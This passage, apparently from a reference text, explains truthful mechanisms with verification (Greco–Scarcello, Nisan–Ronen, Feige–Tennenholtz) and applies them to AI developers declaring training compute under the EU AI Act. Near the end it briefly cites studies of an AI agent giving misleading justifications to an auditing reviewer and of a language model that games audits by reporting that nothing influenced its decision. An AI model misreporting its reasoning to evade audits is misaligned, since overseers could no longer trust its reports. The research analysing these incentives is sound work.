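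If the other researchers' declarations stay fixed, any group that includes *i* contributes to ξᵢ what it can reach with *i* minus what it can reach without *i*.

The part without *i* depends only on the others' ratings. By the fact above, it equals the best they could do with all their papers, whichever set the university submits. So *i* can't make the others look worse by lying.

The part with *i* uses *i*'s verified scores. If *i* is honest, the university's selection is the best one by these scores, and the group can reach the highest value possible with all its members' papers. If *i* lies, the university may submit a different set, from which the group can reach at most that value. This holds for every group, so it also holds for their average.

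The argument holds whether or not the other researchers are honest, so the rule is truthful in the demanding sense defined in the first section. Step 3 uses the others' declared ratings, even though the agency's scores are available, because the university chose the papers by those declared ratings and the fact about smaller groups holds only for the ratings used in the choice.

Suppose the university used verified scores for everyone, and r2 had mistakenly rated p7 at 2 instead of 8. The university would then leave out p7, but r1 could get p7 back in and gain half a point by underrating p2 and p3 further, at 1 each.

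The proof depends on several conditions. The value of a set of papers must be the sum of their separate values, and the university must find the best set, not just a good one. The agency must also be able to value every submitted paper for every researcher, including papers submitted under a colleague's name. For instance, calculating what r1 could reach alone requires the score of p5 even if r2 submitted it. Finally, the researchers must care only about their final score. A later section considers whether similar conditions hold for AI developers, who declare facts that bring duties.

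With this kind of checking, Greco and Scarcello's rule is truthful, always chooses the best outcome, and has payments that sum to zero when everyone is honest. Theorists proved in the 1970s that no rule can combine these three properties without checking. The best-known truthful rules, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms, always choose the best outcome but may need money from outside. In the journal version, Greco and Scarcello also prove that small errors in declarations or measurements change people's results only by a limited amount.

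### How weak the incentive is

The rule removes the gain from lying but often imposes no loss. In the original example, r1 gets 25.5 with or without the lie about p2 and p3. Lupia, Mendicelli and colleagues (2017) correctly note in *Computing the Shapley Value in Allocation Problems* that a strategic self-rating can't improve a researcher's result and can worsen it if the university misses its best total. If the university would reach its best total anyway, the researcher loses nothing by lying.

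This matters because honesty usually takes some effort. Suppose rating p2 and p3 properly takes r1 time worth 0.2 points. If r1 is sure p7 is worth 8, r1 does better to skip the work. If p7 might be worth 6, skipping the work could lose r1 half a point, so r1 should do it only if the chance of that loss is above 40 per cent. The researchers in Greco's talk who rated no more papers than they had to might therefore have kept doing so under the new rule, at least when they thought their other papers were unlikely to matter. A small benefit from lying that the rule does not account for, such as hiding a paper the author finds embarrassing, would have the same effect.

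The agency never scores the papers left out, so lies about them, which carry no penalty, can go unnoticed forever. The university therefore can't treat the ratings of those papers as a reliable record.

A lie that doesn't reduce the liar's payment may still cost somebody else. When r1 rates p2 at 9 instead of 7, r1 still gets 25.5, but r2 now gets 26, because r2's payment depends on r1's declared ratings. Together they receive 51.5 points from a total of 51, and the university has to supply the extra half point. r2 could even afford to reward r1 for exaggerating. The rule doesn't prevent such deals, because it ensures only that nobody gains from their own lie.

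### Calculating the payments

A computer can easily find the best set of papers, even for a large university. Calculating the payments is much harder, because the number of groups doubles with each additional researcher. Ten researchers form about a thousand groups, and a hundred form about 10³⁰.

There is probably no fast general method for calculating the exact payments. Greco and Scarcello proved that the problem is #P-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem in a large class of counting problems. One such problem is counting the ways to make a logical formula true, which is at least as hard as deciding whether there is one. A fast method for the payments would therefore prove that P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

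They therefore offer two approximate rules, which use a random sample of groups. The proof above applies to each group separately, so lying can't help, whichever groups are in the sample, even if the researchers know the sample in advance. The first rule keeps this guarantee, but its payments sum only approximately to zero, and only with high probability. The second rescales the results so that the payments sum to exactly zero when everyone is honest. This weakens the guarantee. A lie still can't raise a researcher's expected result, but it might raise the result for a particular sample.

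The calculation is often easier in practice than in theory. Researchers who share no papers, directly or through a chain of co-authors, don't affect one another's results, so a university can treat each cluster of co-authors separately. Greco reports that the largest cluster at the University of Calabria had 27 members. He also reports that exact payments are quick to calculate when no more than two people compete for the same paper.

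Lupia and colleagues tested such methods on the next Italian assessment, which covered 2011 to 2014 and allowed two papers per researcher. For Sapienza University of Rome, with thousands of researchers, they calculated everyone's share within hours. The results had a 99 per cent probability of being within 5 per cent of the exact figures.

As researchers had expected, the agency scored departments in that assessment by simply adding up the scores of the papers formally assigned to each department's authors. *On the Shapley value and its application to the Italian VQR research* (Demetrescu, Lupia and colleagues, 2019) compares the official results at Sapienza with the Shapley shares and finds significant differences for both departments and individuals. According to Greco, universities in Rome and Calabria were using parts of this work by 2016, but he was still trying to have it adopted nationally.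 The Sapienza studies divided up scores that the agency had already given, so they show that the rule is practical and gives different results, but they didn't test whether it makes people more honest.

### Paying for performance

Greco and Scarcello took the basic form of their payment from Nisan and Ronen's *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2001). The problem there is to divide tasks among computers with different owners so that the last task finishes as early as possible. Each owner declares how long its computer would need for each task. The planner assigns the tasks, watches the computers do them and pays the owners only afterwards.

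The payment has two parts, a compensation and a bonus. The compensation covers the time the computer actually spent. The bonus is the negative of the overall finishing time, calculated from this computer's actual times and the other computers' declared times. The compensation cancels the owner's costs, so the owner is left with the bonus and wants the work to finish as early as possible, just as the planner does.

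Nisan and Ronen give an example with three tasks. Computer A needs 10, 30 and 45 minutes for them, and computer B needs 100, 60 and 100. The best plan gives A the first and third tasks and B the second. Everything then finishes after 60 minutes, and A's bonus is −60.

A's owner could avoid the third task by claiming that A would need 200 minutes for it. The planner would give the task to B, the work would take 100 minutes and A's bonus would fall to −100. If the owner instead claimed that A could do the second task in 4 minutes, A would get all three tasks, take 85 minutes and receive a bonus of −85. Working slowly doesn't help either. If A takes 100 minutes over its two tasks instead of 55, its bonus falls to −100.

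Owners would rather not take part if their bonuses are negative. Nisan and Ronen solve this by paying each owner for the time its computer saves. Without A, B would need 260 minutes for all three tasks, so A's bonus becomes 260 − 60 = 200. Without B, A would need 85 minutes, so B's bonus is 85 − 60 = 25. Greco and Scarcello's ξᵢ extends this idea by averaging what a person adds to every possible group, whereas Nisan and Ronen consider only the whole group.

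Nisan and Ronen's basic payment contains no separate penalty for false declarations, although they write of using performance to "punish" them. Once the planner has assigned the tasks, an owner's payment depends on the computer's actual times and the others' declarations, but not on the owner's own declaration, so the basic payment meets the no-punishment condition. A more general version lets the planner withhold some of the compensation from an owner who lied, but truthfulness doesn't depend on this withholding.

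They also prove the stronger result that declaring the truth and working at full speed is the only strategy in their scheme that is at least as good as any other in all circumstances. Every lie would therefore leave the owner worse off in some situation. But if a lie doesn't change the assignment of tasks in the actual situation, the owner still loses nothing by it, as with r1.

The two schemes differ in what the planner can observe. Nisan and Ronen's planner sees how long A took to do its own tasks but never learns how long A would have taken to do B's. The Italian agency's score for a shared paper applies to both authors, whichever one submitted it. Greco and Scarcello say this extra knowledge is crucial for combining truthfulness, fairness and payments that sum to zero without any punishment.

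The difficult calculation also comes at a different stage, which in Nisan and Ronen's problem is the assignment of tasks. The planner can't settle for a good approximation, because Nisan and Ronen prove that their payments no longer always make honest reporting the best strategy if the planner uses a method that sometimes misses the best assignment.

### Withholding payment from anyone caught

Many other schemes with verification use a simpler rule. Each person keeps the value of what they received and also gets a payment, which drops to zero if the verifier catches them lying. By the first section's definition, this withheld reward is a punishment.

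*Mechanism Design* (Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues, 2012) gives an example of the partial verification that most of these schemes assume, in which a computer's speed can be understated but not overstated. The paper extends the approach to cases in which people can tell any lie and the verifier catches each one with some probability, which may depend on the truth, the declaration or both.

A rule that gives zero points to anyone with a wrong rating can be harsh on small errors. If r1 rates p2 at 9 and the agency scores it at 7, r1 loses all 25.5 points, even though the university may have submitted the same papers it would have chosen with a correct rating. But if r1 underrates p2 and p3 and the university leaves them out, nobody catches the lie and r1 keeps everything.

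Withholding payment does have one practical advantage. The verifier only has to establish that a declaration was false, whereas Greco and Scarcello's rule needs the correct score of every submitted paper. If an inspector can show that a declaration is wrong but can't find the true figure, the university can't calculate ξᵢ, but it can still refuse to pay.

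## Honest mistakes: mechanisms that forgive wrong declarations

As the first section noted, a mismatch between a declaration and a check doesn't prove a lie, so a rule that punishes every mismatch treats honest mistakes and lies alike. In theory this does no harm. If honest people know their own facts and the verifier makes no errors, they never face the penalty, and the designer can set it as high as he likes. Feige and Tennenholtz (2011), in *Mechanism design with uncertain inputs (to err is human, to forgive divine)*, objected that real people make errors. A penalty that nobody expected to use may then fall on them and far exceed the harm they did.

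Their argument concerns facts that are private at first but that others can verify later, such as how long a computer program takes to run. Training compute is one such fact. Greco and Scarcello later extended the argument to cases where the verifier makes errors.

### One machine and a deadline

In Feige and Tennenholtz's problem, several people each have one job for a single machine, which is available for a limited time. Each person wants only to have their job finished before the deadline. The scheduler asks how long each job is and tries to finish as many as possible, without using payments.

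If people know how long their jobs will take, the scheduler can run them from shortest to longest by declared time and stop any job that exceeds its declaration. Someone who declares too short a time loses the job, while overstating it may only mean a longer wait. Honesty is therefore the best strategy, and the machine finishes as many jobs as it can.

Suppose a machine is available for ten hours, and Ann, Ben and Cleo declare jobs of two, three and four hours. Ann's job actually needs three hours. The machine stops it after two, finishes the other two jobs by the end of the ninth hour, and then stands idle for an hour, which would have been enough to finish Ann's job.

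People who foresee this won't declare their best estimates. Ann will add an hour to be safe. The owner of a job that probably takes nine hours will instead declare one hour and hope the job turns out to be short, because an honest declaration would leave it at the back of the queue with no chance of running. If ten such owners do this, the machine can spend all ten hours on their jobs without finishing any.

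### What a little doubt costs

Feige and Tennenholtz model uncertainty in two ways. In the quantitative model, people know how probable each possible length is. In the qualitative model, they have a single best estimate and can't say how far to trust it. A developer that has finished training a model is usually closer to the qualitative case. The number of operations is fixed by then, but calculating it exactly may take more effort than is reasonable.

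For the quantitative model, Feige and Tennenholtz prove that even slight doubt can ruin the schedule. Their proof uses a crowd of jobs in which no job has more than two possible lengths, one twice the other. For a machine available for eight hours, the crowd looks like this:

| Number of jobs | Usual length | Length in one case out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 128 | 2 hours | 1 hour |
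| 2,048 | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| 32,768 | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| 524,288 | 16 hours | 8 hours |

The best plan is to run the eight one-hour jobs and finish them all. But a two-hour job has a one-in-eight chance of finishing within an hour, so its owner has a reason to claim it takes one hour. To keep these 128 owners honest, the scheduler must give them at least as good a chance when they tell the truth as when they lie, and that takes time away from the short jobs. The owners of four-hour jobs then have a reason to claim two hours, and the same problem recurs all the way up the table. Under any rule that makes honesty the best course, the machine finishes at most three jobs on average.

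This damage requires both uncertainty and self-interest. If people knew exactly how long their jobs were, the shortest-first rule would work, and if they were unsure but honest, the scheduler could run the eight short jobs. The result is less alarming in practice, though, because this construction needs about 560,000 jobs to bring the total down from eight to three.

Feige and Tennenholtz therefore aim to guarantee something to each person instead of achieving a high total. They define a person's fair share as roughly the chance of finishing if everyone else had the same kind of job and the scheduler used the time well. One of their rules is truthful and guarantees everyone at least half their fair share.

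The scheduler gives everyone the same expected amount of machine time and lets them exchange it for a lottery ticket for a longer slot. With ten hours and five people, each could have two hours for certain, a one-in-two chance of four hours, or a one-in-five chance of all ten. If Ann's job is equally likely to take three or four hours, a three-hour ticket gives her a one-in-three chance of finishing and a four-hour ticket gives her one in two. The scheduler picks the best ticket for the job she describes, so a false description cannot get her a better one. Feige and Tennenholtz can guarantee only half the fair share because the winning tickets don't always fit into the available hours.

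This rule sometimes leaves the machine idle while people are waiting. If those waiting could use the spare hours, people would choose their tickets with those hours in mind, and an honest description might no longer be their best choice.

### A forgiving queue

The qualitative model has no probabilities, so nobody can calculate the best declaration. Feige and Tennenholtz instead list what a good rule should do. A correct declaration should give the best result, and larger errors should never give better results than smaller ones. Declaring an hour too much should be punished as much as declaring an hour too little. Within these limits, the rule should punish errors as little as possible.

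Their scheduler again starts with the shortest declared job. If a job isn't finished when its declared time runs out, the scheduler adds two hours to its length in the queue and lets it continue when its turn comes. It adds two more for every further hour the job runs without finishing. In the example, Ann's job counts as a four-hour job once it has run for two hours. Ben's job then goes ahead of it, and the machine finishes all three jobs by the end of the tenth hour.

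If the true length is *t* and the declared length is *r*, the job's length in the queue when it finishes is

*t* + |*r* − *t*|.

Ann's job therefore counts as four hours whether she declares two or four. When all declarations are correct, the queue works exactly like the shortest-first rule and finishes as many jobs as possible.

The scheduler adds two hours because adding one would only correct the declaration. Ann's job would count as three hours, just as if she had declared the truth, while declaring four hours would still have moved it back. Anyone in doubt would then declare too little. The second hour is a small penalty that makes both kinds of error equally bad for the person who makes them, so this forgiving rule, unlike Greco and Scarcello's, punishes in the strict sense used earlier.

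Forgiveness also has limits in this model. The owner of a nine-hour job who declares one hour still takes some time from the others before the scheduler moves the job back. If he had no chance of finishing anyway, he loses nothing by declaring one hour. Feige and Tennenholtz concede that their conditions won't always persuade people to give their best estimate, and they leave the question of how people would really behave to psychologists.

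### How far an error can change the result

Greco and Scarcello prove a more general limit on the effect of errors under their payment rule. Write *T* for everyone's true ratings and *S* for the ratings they state. For each researcher *i*,

|uᵢ(*T*) − uᵢ(*S*)| ≤ 3 × dist(*T*, *S*),

where uᵢ is what the researcher ends up with. To find the distance, take any group of researchers and any set of papers, and work out the best total the group could reach. Then replace some or all of the researchers' true ratings with their stated ones. The distance is the largest change in the best total that such replacements can cause, over all groups and all sets of papers.

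The constant of 3 comes from the two parts of the credit a researcher gets for each group. Errors can change what the group can reach with the researcher by at most twice the distance, and what it can reach without the researcher by at most the distance. Together these add up to at most three times the distance, and averaging over the groups doesn't change that limit.

In the earlier example, suppose r2 honestly rates paper p7 at 7 points when it is worth 8. The distance is 1, so nobody's result can change by more than 3 points. In fact, the worst that can happen is that the university leaves out p7 and submits another paper worth 7, and both researchers get 25 points instead of 25.5.

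The theorem measures errors by their effect on the total value of the papers, which changes gradually as the ratings change, whereas a compute threshold takes effect all at once. A developer that used 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP and declares 9.9 × 10²⁴ is off by only 2 per cent, but the error removes all of its extra EU duties. Honest errors therefore matter most for models close to the threshold, and there may be many of these. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold within months.

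### How precise an honest compute figure can be

The European Commission accepts any method of estimating training compute, as long as the developer's best judgement is that the error is within 30 per cent of the reported figure. If a developer reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵. The developer has to document its assumptions and how uncertain they are.

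A developer can work from its chips, using the formula

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak speed and U the average share of that speed they achieved. Ordinary records should supply the number of chips and the time, and the manufacturer publishes the peak speed. The share is harder to establish. In one of its own examples, the Commission estimates the compute for an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours. It assumes a share of 50 per cent and arrives at about 10²³ FLOP, the level above which it generally treats a model as general-purpose. At 40 per cent the answer would have been 8.6 × 10²², which is below that level.

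The alternative is to count the operations that the model's design requires. For many large language models, a good approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in training. The model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to learn from it. The formula doesn't suit models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Repeated text is another trap. One model in the Commission's examples went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. A developer that counted the text only once would report less than 1 per cent of the true figure.

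The two methods can also give different totals even when both are done properly. To save memory, developers often have chips calculate some intermediate results twice. The Commission doesn't require developers to count the repeated calculations, but chip-hours include them, so a developer using chip-hours may have to subtract them.

### Which work counts

The two formulas are of little use until the developer knows which work to include. The Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposed a wider rule, under which a developer counts everything it spends on the project, with a few exceptions.

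| Work | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Exempt | Exempt if others made it and released it for free |
| Failed experiments | Exempt if they helped only by teaching people something | Count if they were part of the project |
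| Training a larger model in order to distil it | Exempt | Counts |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Exempt | Counts |
| Testing the model | Exempt if purely diagnostic | Counts, unless its only purpose is to reduce risks to society |

Distillation, in which a developer uses one model's outputs to train another, makes the largest difference. Before the Commission settled the guidelines, FIZ Karlsruhe complained in its response, *GPAI Consultation*, that nobody could tell whether such preparatory steps counted. The Commission then exempted the training of the parent model, although the compute used to generate private data with it still counts. Casper and colleagues think such an exemption is a loophole. They point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek put the direct cost of its V3 model at less than $6 million, which left out the cost of training the model from which it distilled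 some of V3's abilities.

Reinforcement learning raises similar questions. The model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Developers must count the compute used for learning, because learning changes the model's parameters, and the general rule seems to cover the attempts too. They needn't count the compute used to train a separate model that scores the attempts. But the Commission's list of exemptions doesn't mention the compute used to run that model, so two careful developers could treat it differently.

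Casper and colleagues also criticise the counting rules of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for leaving out repeated calculations and abandoned versions of a model. Their own rule is harder to abuse, but it requires more estimates and so could bring more honest errors. For instance, a developer that buys answers from another company's model often can't know how much compute they took, so Casper and colleagues would let it make a reasonable estimate, perhaps from the price. They also propose a separate threshold for cost, because a developer can reduce its compute by paying people to write data instead of generating it.

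A developer that disagrees with the European Commission's list has some room to argue. The Commission notes that its guidelines aren't legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

### Two counts of one model

Suppose a developer trains a model with 300 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. The second formula gives 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the main run. The developer also generated three batches of synthetic data. It found the first two disappointing, changed its method and used only the third.

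The Commission counts samples that a developer generates and discards while selecting the best ones, but it exempts failed data-generation experiments if the developer discards the results. The first two batches could fit either description.

| Work | FLOP if the first two batches were failed experiments | FLOP if they were discarded samples |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | 9.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.3 × 10²⁴ |
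| Third batch | 0.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.5 × 10²⁴ |
| First two batches | not counted | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | 9.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.08 × 10²⁵ |

Only the higher total passes the EU's threshold, but the developer could defend either total without misstating a fact. The choice of method could matter just as much. Suppose the main run used 6.3 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. If the chips achieved 40 per cent of their peak speed, the first formula also gives about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 45 per cent, the main run alone passes the threshold.

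### When a low figure may not be a mistake

A developer with these two totals will probably prefer the lower one. One objection to forgiveness is that a developer with no honest doubt can do the same. If it knows it used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it can record 9.6 × 10²⁴ and not notify the Commission. The true figure is within 30 per cent of the recorded one, so anyone trying to prove a lie would have to show what the developer really believed.

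Fixed counting rules would remove some of these choices. If the Commission ruled that all discarded batches count, the lower total in the example would be wrong. The Commission could also make developers choose a method before training starts, so that they can't calculate the figure both ways and keep the lower result. Casper and colleagues would require an itemised report that an auditor can check, with reasons for every estimate and exemption. The auditor could then see that a developer had left out two batches and ask why.

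Detailed rules also encourage what Casper and colleagues call "creative compliance", in which a developer arranges its work to fit the exemptions. Under the Commission's rules, it might publish its synthetic data so that generating the data no longer counts. Casper and colleagues suggest regulators could still count anything the same developer released in, say, the six months before the project began. They would also treat companies that formally work together on a model as one developer, so that partners can't each declare a small part. Feige and Tennenholtz's shortest-first rule has the same weakness, since someone could split a long job into several short ones and submit them under different names.

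A tolerance band such as the Commission's 30 per cent can protect honest developers, but if a regulator accepted every figure within the band, developers willing to understate their compute could use almost 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP without taking on the extra duties. It would be safer to correct any figure that a check shows to be wrong and use the band only to decide whether to consider a fine.

The regulator could also require a notification whenever the band around an estimate reaches the threshold, which happens for estimates above about 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer that used more than 10²⁵ FLOP could then avoid notifying only by declaring a figure so low that the error falls outside the band. However, some developers below the threshold would also have to notify.

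Regulators can also look at the direction of errors. Honest mistakes should sometimes raise the reported figure and sometimes lower it. If each direction were equally likely and the errors were independent, the chance that five errors would all lower the figure would be 1 in 32. Few developers train five models near a threshold, but an itemised report contains many estimates that an auditor could compare with the records.

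But the errors may not be independent, because one wrong assumption about chip speed can lower every line of a report. Forgetting an item also always makes the total too low, so even careful developers may underreport more often than they overreport. Even with clear proof of deliberate manipulation, Greco and Scarcello would have the punishment match only the part of the discrepancy that the manipulation caused. A run of low figures isn't clear proof of manipulation, but it would give a regulator good reason to ask for the underlying records.

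## What changes when a declaration brings obligations instead of payments

Greco and Scarcello don't need to penalize a wrong rating because, under their rule, a researcher gains nothing by giving one on purpose. That result relies on four conditions in particular. The Italian universities meet all four, while AI developers partly meet the last and none of the others.

| Condition | Italian universities | AI developers |
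|---|---|---|
| The declarer shares in the value of a good joint decision | Researchers lose credit if the university submits worse papers | The public gains most from a correct classification, and the developer pays for it |
| The verifier checks everything that earns value | Only submitted papers earn funding, and the agency scores all of them | A model earns revenue whether or not anyone has checked its compute |
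| The settlement waits for the check | The university divides the credit after the agency has scored the papers | The developer starts earning when it releases the model, often before any check |
| The facts are objective | The agency's score counts as the paper's value | Compute is a physical quantity, but developers can count it in several ways |

### Who gains from a correct decision

When r1's lie made the university submit a worse paper, r1 bore half the loss. But if a developer misleads a regulator into treating a dangerous model as an ordinary one, other people bear most of the risk, and the developer avoids the cost of meeting its obligations. An accident might lead to stricter rules for the whole industry, but that developer would bear only part of the burden.

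Suppose the duties cost a developer €10 million and prevent €50 million of public harm. The regulator could give the developer a stake in the right decision by paying it a fifth of the benefit, but that €10 million would cover the developer's entire cost of compliance.

### Earnings outside the scheme

In an appendix, Greco and Scarcello apply their rule to machines that run jobs before a deadline. The owners declare their machines' speeds, and the scheduler times the machines afterwards. Greco and Scarcello assume that no machine can earn anything from outside jobs, and the rule can fail without this assumption.

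Suppose there are six jobs worth €10 each, and machine A has time for all six while machine B has time for three. Under the rule, A's owner ends up with €45 and B's with €15, however the scheduler divides the jobs. If A's owner is honest, A may have to run five jobs, since every machine gets at least one. If the owner claims that A is half as fast as it really is, A gets only three. The scheduler then detects A's true speed and still bases the payment on it, so the owner again ends up with €45.

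The owner gains nothing by lying if A has no outside work. But if A can run other people's jobs in its spare time for €5 each, lying guarantees the owner an extra €15, whereas honesty might bring only €5.

AI developers do nearly all their business outside the scheme, so a developer that leaves a training run out of its declaration still has the model and can sell access to it at full price. A regulator that ignores undeclared models would therefore miss the ones that developers have most reason to hide. Greco and Scarcello's verifier, by contrast, can safely ignore the papers left out, because if a researcher underrates a paper and the university omits it, the paper earns its author nothing.

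This is the decisive difference between the two cases, and a better payment formula would not remove it. The regulator has to either find the hidden training run or make declaring it worth more to the developer than hiding it.

### What can wait for a check

A university can hold back its researchers' credit until the agency has finished scoring. A regulator can likewise hold back a grant, but it can't hold back a developer's revenue unless the law forbids releasing a model before a check.

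Even a compulsory check may not be enough. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed US framework under which the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate models before release. The centre could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. The requirement would bind developers only to the extent that the centre had enough staff and tools to meet its deadlines.

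### Facts that developers can change

Compute fits the fourth condition fairly well, apart from disputes over how to count it. Training data can fit less well, because a developer may be able to change the fact being measured without saying anything false.

*Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) examines schemes that pay authors according to how much their work contributed to a model's output. A developer can lower the measured contribution by training a finished model further on the authors' texts or by making it unlearn material it got for free. It needn't deceive the third party that calculates the contributions or even know the formula. Both operations have ordinary technical uses, so the developer can plausibly deny that it wanted to pay authors less.

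A professor can't change the quality of published work after hearing how the agency will score it. AI developers can change their compute use or training data before declaring it, so a truthful mechanism for them would also have to ensure that nobody gains by doing so. The paper recommends testing any new scheme by assuming that everyone will follow its rules while pursuing their own interests.

### A threshold model

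The following model is this reference's own illustration, with invented figures. A developer has trained a model above the compute threshold. The resulting duties would cost it C, including any revenue it loses by releasing the model later. If it declares the true figure, the regulator confirms it and the duties apply. If it declares a figure below the threshold, the regulator checks with probability q, and a check always reveals the true figure. A false declaration that nobody checks brings neither cost nor reward.

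The regulator can offer a reward R or threaten a fine F. The developer cares only about money. The last column of the table assumes that C is €10 million and q is 0.2.

| Rule | Result of honesty | Average result of lying | Honesty is at least as good if | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction alone | −C | −qC | q = 1 | Never |
| Reward for every developer verified above the threshold | R − C | q(R − C) | R ≥ C | R ≥ €10 million |
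| Reward withheld from those who declared wrongly | R − C | −qC | R ≥ (1 − q)C | R ≥ €8 million |
| Fine and no reward | −C | −q(C + F) | F ≥ C(1 − q)/q | F ≥ €40 million |

Only the first two rules use no punishment in the strict sense. Under the rule that rewards everyone, a liar whom the regulator catches gets the same reward and the same duties as an honest developer. Honesty therefore requires

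R − C ≥ q(R − C), or (1 − q)(R − C) ≥ 0.

If q is below 1, this holds only when R is at least C, so the regulator has to cover the entire cost of the duties. Better checking doesn't reduce this amount, which is still €10 million at q = 0.99. If q is exactly 1, the developer is indifferent whatever the reward. Correction alone then removes the gain from lying, but it gives the developer no positive reason to be honest.

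Better checking reduces the temptation to lie even when R is less than C. A liar gains (1 − q)(C − R) on average. Without any reward, this is €8 million when q is 0.2 and €500,000 when q is 0.95. Many developers wouldn't risk a scandal, or rely on their engineers to keep quiet, for €500,000, although the model's strict answer assumes they would lie for any gain, however small.

Withholding the reward from liars makes it cheaper, because they now risk losing something. The regulator can also combine a withheld reward with a fine, in which case the condition becomes

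R + qF ≥ (1 − q)C.

At q = 0.2, each €5 million added to the fine reduces the necessary reward by €1 million, so a €20 million fine would cut the reward from €8 million to €4 million. If ten developers are all honest, the government pays €80 million in rewards under the third rule and collects no fines under the fourth.

The condition for fines also appears in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), which models an AI agent that has to justify a proposed action to a reviewer, who may audit the justification. If a misleading justification takes as much effort to prepare as an honest one, the paper's condition for honesty reduces to F ≥ C(1 − q)/q.

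Often, though, lying costs more. Suppose a developer would have to spend an extra €3 million to falsify its chip records convincingly. The necessary fine then falls from €40 million to €25 million. Rules that make developers keep several sets of records, which a liar would have to alter consistently, can therefore do some of the work of a fine. (The inequality printed in the paper has the two preparation costs the wrong way round, but the correct version follows from its payoff formulas.)

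The regulator must also check developers that declare low figures or stay silent. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) considers a language model that must report which factors influenced its decision, when auditors concentrate on the factors it calls important. The model then does best by reporting that nothing mattered. Likewise, if a regulator checked only the developers that notified it, q would be zero for all the others, and no fine would be large enough to deter them from underreporting.

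### When the cost of the duties varies

A regulator won't know exactly how much the duties it imposes cost each developer. Suppose they cost one developer €6 million and another €15 million, and the regulator pays €10 million to every developer it verifies above the threshold. The second developer still gains by lying, because the payment is €5 million less than its duties cost.

The first developer makes a profit of €4 million by being above the threshold. It can't get the money by overstating its figure, because the regulator verifies every claim. But if its next model would fall just short, it may train that model a little longer to qualify.

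Raising the reward to €15 million would remove the second developer's reason to lie and increase the first developer's profit to €9 million. Developers would also have a reason to exaggerate their costs to the regulator, which would then need to verify a second declaration.

### Fines with a legal limit

If the law limits the fine, the regulator can make up for it only by checking more often or offering a reward. Rearranging the condition gives the necessary chance of detection without a reward:

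q ≥ C/(C + F).

Suppose the duties cost €10 million, and a developer caught misreporting must pay a fine and still carry them out. If its maximum fine under the AI Act is €15 million, the chance of detection would have to be at least 40 per cent for misreporting to save it no money on average. In South Korea, where the fine is very small, the chance would have to be about 99.8 per cent. For a developer that plans to avoid the fine by obeying its first corrective order, detection would have to be certain.

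A limited fine can still be useful when combined with a withheld reward. With a €15 million fine and q = 0.2, withholding a reward of €5 million would be enough, compared with €8 million without the fine.

### Fining an honest developer by mistake

So far the checks have made no errors. Suppose instead that the regulator fines an honest developer with probability e, while it still catches a liar with probability q. The fine must then satisfy

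F ≥ C(1 − q)/(q − e).

With q at 0.2 and e at 0.05, the fine needed to deter lying rises from €40 million to about €53 million, and an honest developer pays €2.7 million on average for the regulator's mistakes. If e is 0.1, the fine has to be €80 million and honest developers lose €8 million on average, which may keep some of them out of the market. As e approaches q, the fine needed grows without limit, because a developer is nearly as likely to be fined for telling the truth as for lying.

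*OVIG* (2026) reaches a similar limit in a scheme for checking that a contractor has trained a model as agreed. The customer sets aside the contractor's fee, and the contractor puts down a deposit. Checkers examine a sample of the training process. If the sample passes, the contractor receives the fee and gets the deposit back. If it fails, the contractor can lose the deposit. A suitable fee and deposit exist as long as the checkers are more likely to catch a cheat than to reject honest work.

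A regulator could require a deposit like the one in *OVIG*, which would at least ensure that a small company could pay its fine. The fee would be harder to copy, because the customer in *OVIG* wants the work done and would have paid for it anyway, whereas a regulator has to find something to offer.

### What a late check is worth to a liar

A developer can also gain from a false declaration if the regulator catches it late. Suppose the duties last two years and cost the same each month, and a check is certain (q = 1) but comes after six months. If the developer takes on its duties only from then on, it saves €2.5 million, so correction no longer leaves it indifferent between honest and false reporting.

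A reward for every developer verified above the threshold doesn't help here. An honest developer ends up with R − €10 million and a late one with R − €7.5 million, so no reward is large enough to make honesty the better choice. The regulator could solve this by paying the reward monthly, so that a developer that is six months late loses a quarter of it. A total reward of €10 million would then be enough again.

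It could also charge the late developer the €2.5 million it saved, plus interest. This need not be a punishment, because the charge would only restore the financial position the developer would have been in had it declared honestly, and anyone who had skipped six months of duties would owe the same, whatever they had declared. But as with the EU's backdated duties, money can't replace a safety test missed before release.

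### Rewards that only make the duties lighter

The EU already offers one possible reward, which is the lighter supervision, and perhaps smaller fines, for developers that follow its code of practice.

Lighter supervision can reduce the burden of declaring an AI model, but it can't make declaring better than hiding, because a developer that hides its model from the regulator has no supervision at all. In the formal model, lighter supervision can reach R = C only if the regulator removes the duties completely, and then there is no point in asking for the declaration.

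Faster review has the same limit. Suppose the US government promised developers with accurate records a ten-day review, instead of the 30 days its voluntary framework allows. An honest developer would save up to 20 days, while one that avoided the review altogether would save 30.

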